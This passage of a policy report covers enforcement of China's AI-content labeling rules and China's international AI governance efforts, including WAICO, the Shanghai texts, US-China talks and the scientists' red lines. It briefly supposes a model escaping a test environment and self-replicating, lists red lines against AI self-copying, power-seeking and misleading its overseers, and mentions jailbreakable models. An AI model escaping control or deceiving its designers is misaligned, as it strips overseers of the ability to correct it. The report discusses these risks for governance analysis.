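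These numbers show that companies built the system and used it on a very large scale, but they don't include the share of AI posts that went unlabeled, which is needed to calculate a compliance rate. In early June 2026, OCPL's researcher still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* also describes unlabeled landscapes and clips that mix real and generated footage. Both are informal observations, so they can't be used to estimate the rate either.

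More systematic tests exist for platforms outside mainland China. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content, but did so inconsistently. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI's models, so machine-readable marks can work well when the platform looks for them. In an earlier test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only one app told users that the video was fake. The same test on Douyin or Xiaohongshu would show much more about how well China's rule works than the official totals do.

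*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered labeled content less accurate and engaged with it less. The labels did not change their support for the policy discussed, a universal basic income, or make them more distrustful in general. Because a label describes only how content was made, a true article written with AI could also lose credibility.

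### Traceability and speech

Officials want the labels to make content traceable as well as warn viewers. The CAC says they should help identify who generated a piece of content and where it came from, and Yu describes a system with "end-to-end traceability". The metadata does not contain the user's name, but the *Regulations on the Indepth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to verify their users' identities, for example with a phone or identity card number. A provider could therefore use the content number in a file to find the account that made it, and then the person behind the account. The Labeling Measures also ask providers to share label information to help fight crime.

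The case for this kind of tracing is strongest with fraud and impersonation, where victims often have no other way to find the culprit. But the same metadata could identify someone who made a satirical video about an official, and Chinese regulators also police political speech. Criminals have the most reason to strip the metadata, while ordinary users will often leave it in place, so the loss of privacy probably falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Police also found Xu, the author of the gambling rumor, within days in March 2025, almost six months before the labeling rule took effect.

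### Campaigns and penalties

Most of the enforcement figures come from "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns, the CAC's recurring drives against online content it considers harmful. According to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025), a three-month campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025. The first phase focused on AI products and on labeling and detection, and the second on abuses such as rumors, sexual content and impersonation. The CAC reported clearing 960,000 items in two months, though these included much besides unlabeled AI content. OCPL compares this figure with the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload each day.

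The 2026 campaign was bigger, with more than 5.61 million items removed and action taken against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors. AI services also tightened their labeling during the campaign, but Xinhua gives no separate count of labeling violations, so the removals are mainly evidence of content control.

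A campaign in February 2026 dealt more directly with labeling. Regulators penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabeled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). But the violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures, so many of the posts would have broken other rules even with a label. The same month, Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI posts whose authors had not declared them. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) links the decision to complaints about realistic fake videos of public figures.

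The clearest labeling case against companies came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC named three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the regulator found they had not effectively implemented the required labels, in violation of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures. Officials summoned those responsible, ordered corrections, and issued warnings and penalties. Reuters notes that the CAC gave no details, so it is unclear whether ByteDance paid a fine, or whether any fine was large enough to matter to a company of that size.

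In September 2026 the CAC included another labeling case in a batch of enforcement examples that were mostly about data protection and cybersecurity. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists it as one of four cases that companies should study closely. Yu had written in February that the CAC would deal strictly with platforms that repeatedly refused to fix problems, which suggests that a first violation will usually bring an order to correct it.

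## China's proposals for global AI governance, from the Shanghai Declaration to a new organization

Between 2024 and 2026, China sought to persuade other governments to accept its ideas about AI by offering them training, publishing two sets of principles and actions, and founding an international organization by treaty. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift from infrastructure and technical standards toward reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. The main venue has been the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual July event in Shanghai that began in 2018 and has grown along with China's AI ambitions, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026).

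### Offers of training and access

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. In March, China had co-sponsored the US resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese resolution covers only non-military AI and creates no legal duties.

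That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It aims to narrow the AI and digital divides and help the Global South (roughly, developing countries) benefit equitably, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The plan includes a commitment to hold ten training programs or seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

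Xi Jinping promised much more in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training is still modest. If the places were shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year.

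These offers require almost nothing of the countries that accept them. They could still improve safety indirectly, because a government with trained staff can better test the AI systems it imports.

### Two texts from Shanghai

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is a statement of principles from the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes it as an attempt to extend and carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. A year later, the conference adopted a longer text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Safety is the tenth of its 13 points, which also include data centers, open-source software and water efficiency.

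Both texts speak of what "we" will do or need to do, but neither names any governments as signatories. No particular country has therefore promised to carry them out. The wording of the safety clauses is also loose:

| Text | Safety clause | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration | AI technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced" | No, since it sets no level of traceability |
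| Shanghai Declaration | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | Partly: a country either has such a system or lacks one, but the system could be very weak |
| Shanghai Declaration | Prevent terrorists and organized criminals from using AI for illegal activities | No, since it names no measures |
| Action Plan | "conduct timely risk assessment of AI" | No, since "timely" has no definition |
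| Action Plan | Regular safety assessments of AI in public services | Partly: the assessments would leave records, but the plan sets no interval or method |
| Action Plan | "explore traceability management systems for AI services" | Barely, since a single study would count as exploring |
| Action Plan | "support the establishment and early operation" of two UN bodies on AI | Yes |

The two UN bodies are a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled their terms of reference in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. The most specific clause is therefore about institutions and sets no requirements for building or testing models. The clause on public services requires so little that a government could meet it by sending each ministry a one-page questionnaire every year.

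Much of the Action Plan's point on safety resembles work that China was already doing at home, so China would have had to change little to follow it. The plan recommends grading risks, tracing AI services and preparing for emergencies. Within two months of its release, TC260 had published a five-grade risk scale and emergency guidelines, and the Labeling Measures had taken effect.

China's international texts have been vaguer about extreme risks than its domestic guidance. Neither text mentions self-replication or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Declaration calls for "human decision-making and supervision" and both refer to "controllability", but neither describes what would happen if people lost control of a system. TC260 wrote about all of these dangers in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, two months after the Declaration. Perhaps Chinese diplomats left them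 out because governments with little AI of their own care more about access to the technology.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the WAIC on 26 July 2025. He argued that global AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a framework and rules with broad support. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country formally announced that it would join before the signing.

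On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, and WAICO had 38 by November.

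Existing ties with China probably helped WAICO attract members. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI by leaders of that Eurasian bloc and names nine countries, all of which are on SESEC's list of WAICO members. India also belongs to the bloc but is on neither list.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to develop AI that is available to all, expand cooperation, bridge the AI divide, and jointly address AI risks while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, and coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards.

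WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can approve a decision. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of them could approve a decision if all 26 voted. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves.

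The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to ratify. Magliveras warns that the low threshold lets WAICO start early but could leave it very small if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

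WAICO has a safety aim but no evident power to enforce it. If a company in a member state found that its new model could break out of a test environment and copy itself to other servers, the Council could discuss the case, share advice or propose a common standard. But none of the functions that Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect the model, demand the test results or stop the release. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. That seems unlikely soon, since Xinhua reported three days after the signing that membership would place no unnecessary constraints on countries' AI development. The same report lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity building, practical cooperation in technology and industry, and support for the UN.

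### The argument over WAICO

China presents WAICO as a way to address unequal access to AI. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi says it responds to the call of the Global South, and Xinhua links it to making AI "an international public good". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

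This argument for representation is strong because most countries have no leading AI developer, but their people will still use the technology and suffer from its accidents. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Chinese companies can offer these countries advanced open-weight models at a much lower price than the leading American ones. But it also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed whether to keep letting foreigners download model weights. The models are less attractive as a public good if Beijing can withdraw them. However, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

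Critics object to WAICO's place outside the UN system. The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan both call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, but China has founded a separate body in Shanghai. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), considers this part of a strategy to build parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. Caster expects WAICO to make China's state-centered approach seem normal, so that members then promote it in more influential forums. China says WAICO will support the UN's work, but another organization could also worsen the fragmentation that Li complained about.

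WAICO's limited membership is another weakness. Asia Society notes that no major Western democracy has joined, and of the 37 members on SESEC's list, only China is home to leading developers of frontier models. This gap matters little for training courses, but a safety standard that left out every American company would miss many of the most capable models. Such a standard could still do some good, because people around the world download Chinese models. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, writes that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could help if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

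Blablová also finds the organization vague and thinks it mostly brings together projects China already runs with individual countries. On this view, Chinese norms would spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or simply to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Other critics worry mainly about American interests. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of China's regulatory approach would help Chinese companies export their models and would raise costs for American firms. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, fears that countries will become dependent on Chinese technology. A country could have good reasons to avoid that dependence even if the models were safe.

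Blablová's reading fits the published evidence best for now, since WAICO has announced plenty of cooperation but no safety rules. The first technical standard WAICO adopts will test Caster's prediction much better than the speeches in Shanghai.

### Seoul, Paris and CnAISDA

China has also taken part in the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023, where it signed a declaration warning of potentially catastrophic harm from advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as AI that helps make chemical or biological weapons or evades human oversight. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, did sign the separate company commitments in Seoul.

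Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China at the Paris summit in February 2025. This time China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement focused on inclusion, sustainability and access to AI, much like China's own proposals. It set no thresholds for severe risks. China's signature is therefore weak evidence about its position on catastrophic risk.

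Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris summit as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It has mainly represented China in exchanges with foreign institutes and experts. It also gives its members a way to coordinate research and advise the government.

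Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of a government department, and its own technical staff test models from leading companies, sometimes before release. CnAISDA did not start with a comparable testing operation or any legal right to examine a company's model. Its members do have technical expertise, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of July 2025 showed, but a foreign government cannot assume that CnAISDA has tested an unreleased Chinese model for dangers. Nor can it rely on the filing system for this, since that system mainly checks content.

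### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to US restrictions on its technology sector. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

Six months later Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is one of the few between the US and China that directly addresses a catastrophic use of AI, but it covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyze radar data or recommend a launch. If it gave a person a false warning and five minutes to respond, human control would offer much less protection than it appears to. The statement also included no means of verification.

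Before the US and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, Singer (2026) argued that the time was much better for AI diplomacy than in 2024. He added that the two countries could not make AI safe alone, because measures such as better physical security at biological laboratories need to be global. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After another summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

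### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on far more than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western researchers together, and at their meeting in Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed five red lines. According to their statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
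- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu; Xue Lan, who heads a national expert committee on AI governance; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Western signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list is much more specific than either WAIC text, though words such as "unduly" and "substantially" would need thresholds before a regulator could use them.

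In Venice that September, the participants called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate safety, and fund research on verification. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 asked for safety assurances from developers and for red lines that countries could verify. Yao signed all three statements, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed the one from Shanghai.

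Chinese official texts may show traces of the red lines, but influence is hard to prove. Version 1.0 of TC260's Framework, which covers several of the same dangers, came out six months after the Beijing meeting. However, TC260's chatbot document, which has a sentence on deception and self-replication, dates from 29 February 2024, shortly before the meeting. Chinese standards writers were therefore already thinking about some of these dangers, possibly because they talk to the same experts.

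The descriptions of danger overlap much more than the proposed responses do. TC260 has not turned any of the five red lines into a prohibition. The Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework does call for developers to stop at a red line, but it is voluntary. The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and Li Qiang opened the WAIC in the same city the next day. According to China Daily, the risks he named were machine hallucinations, deepfakes and AI proliferation. The conference adopted an Action Plan that contained no red lines.
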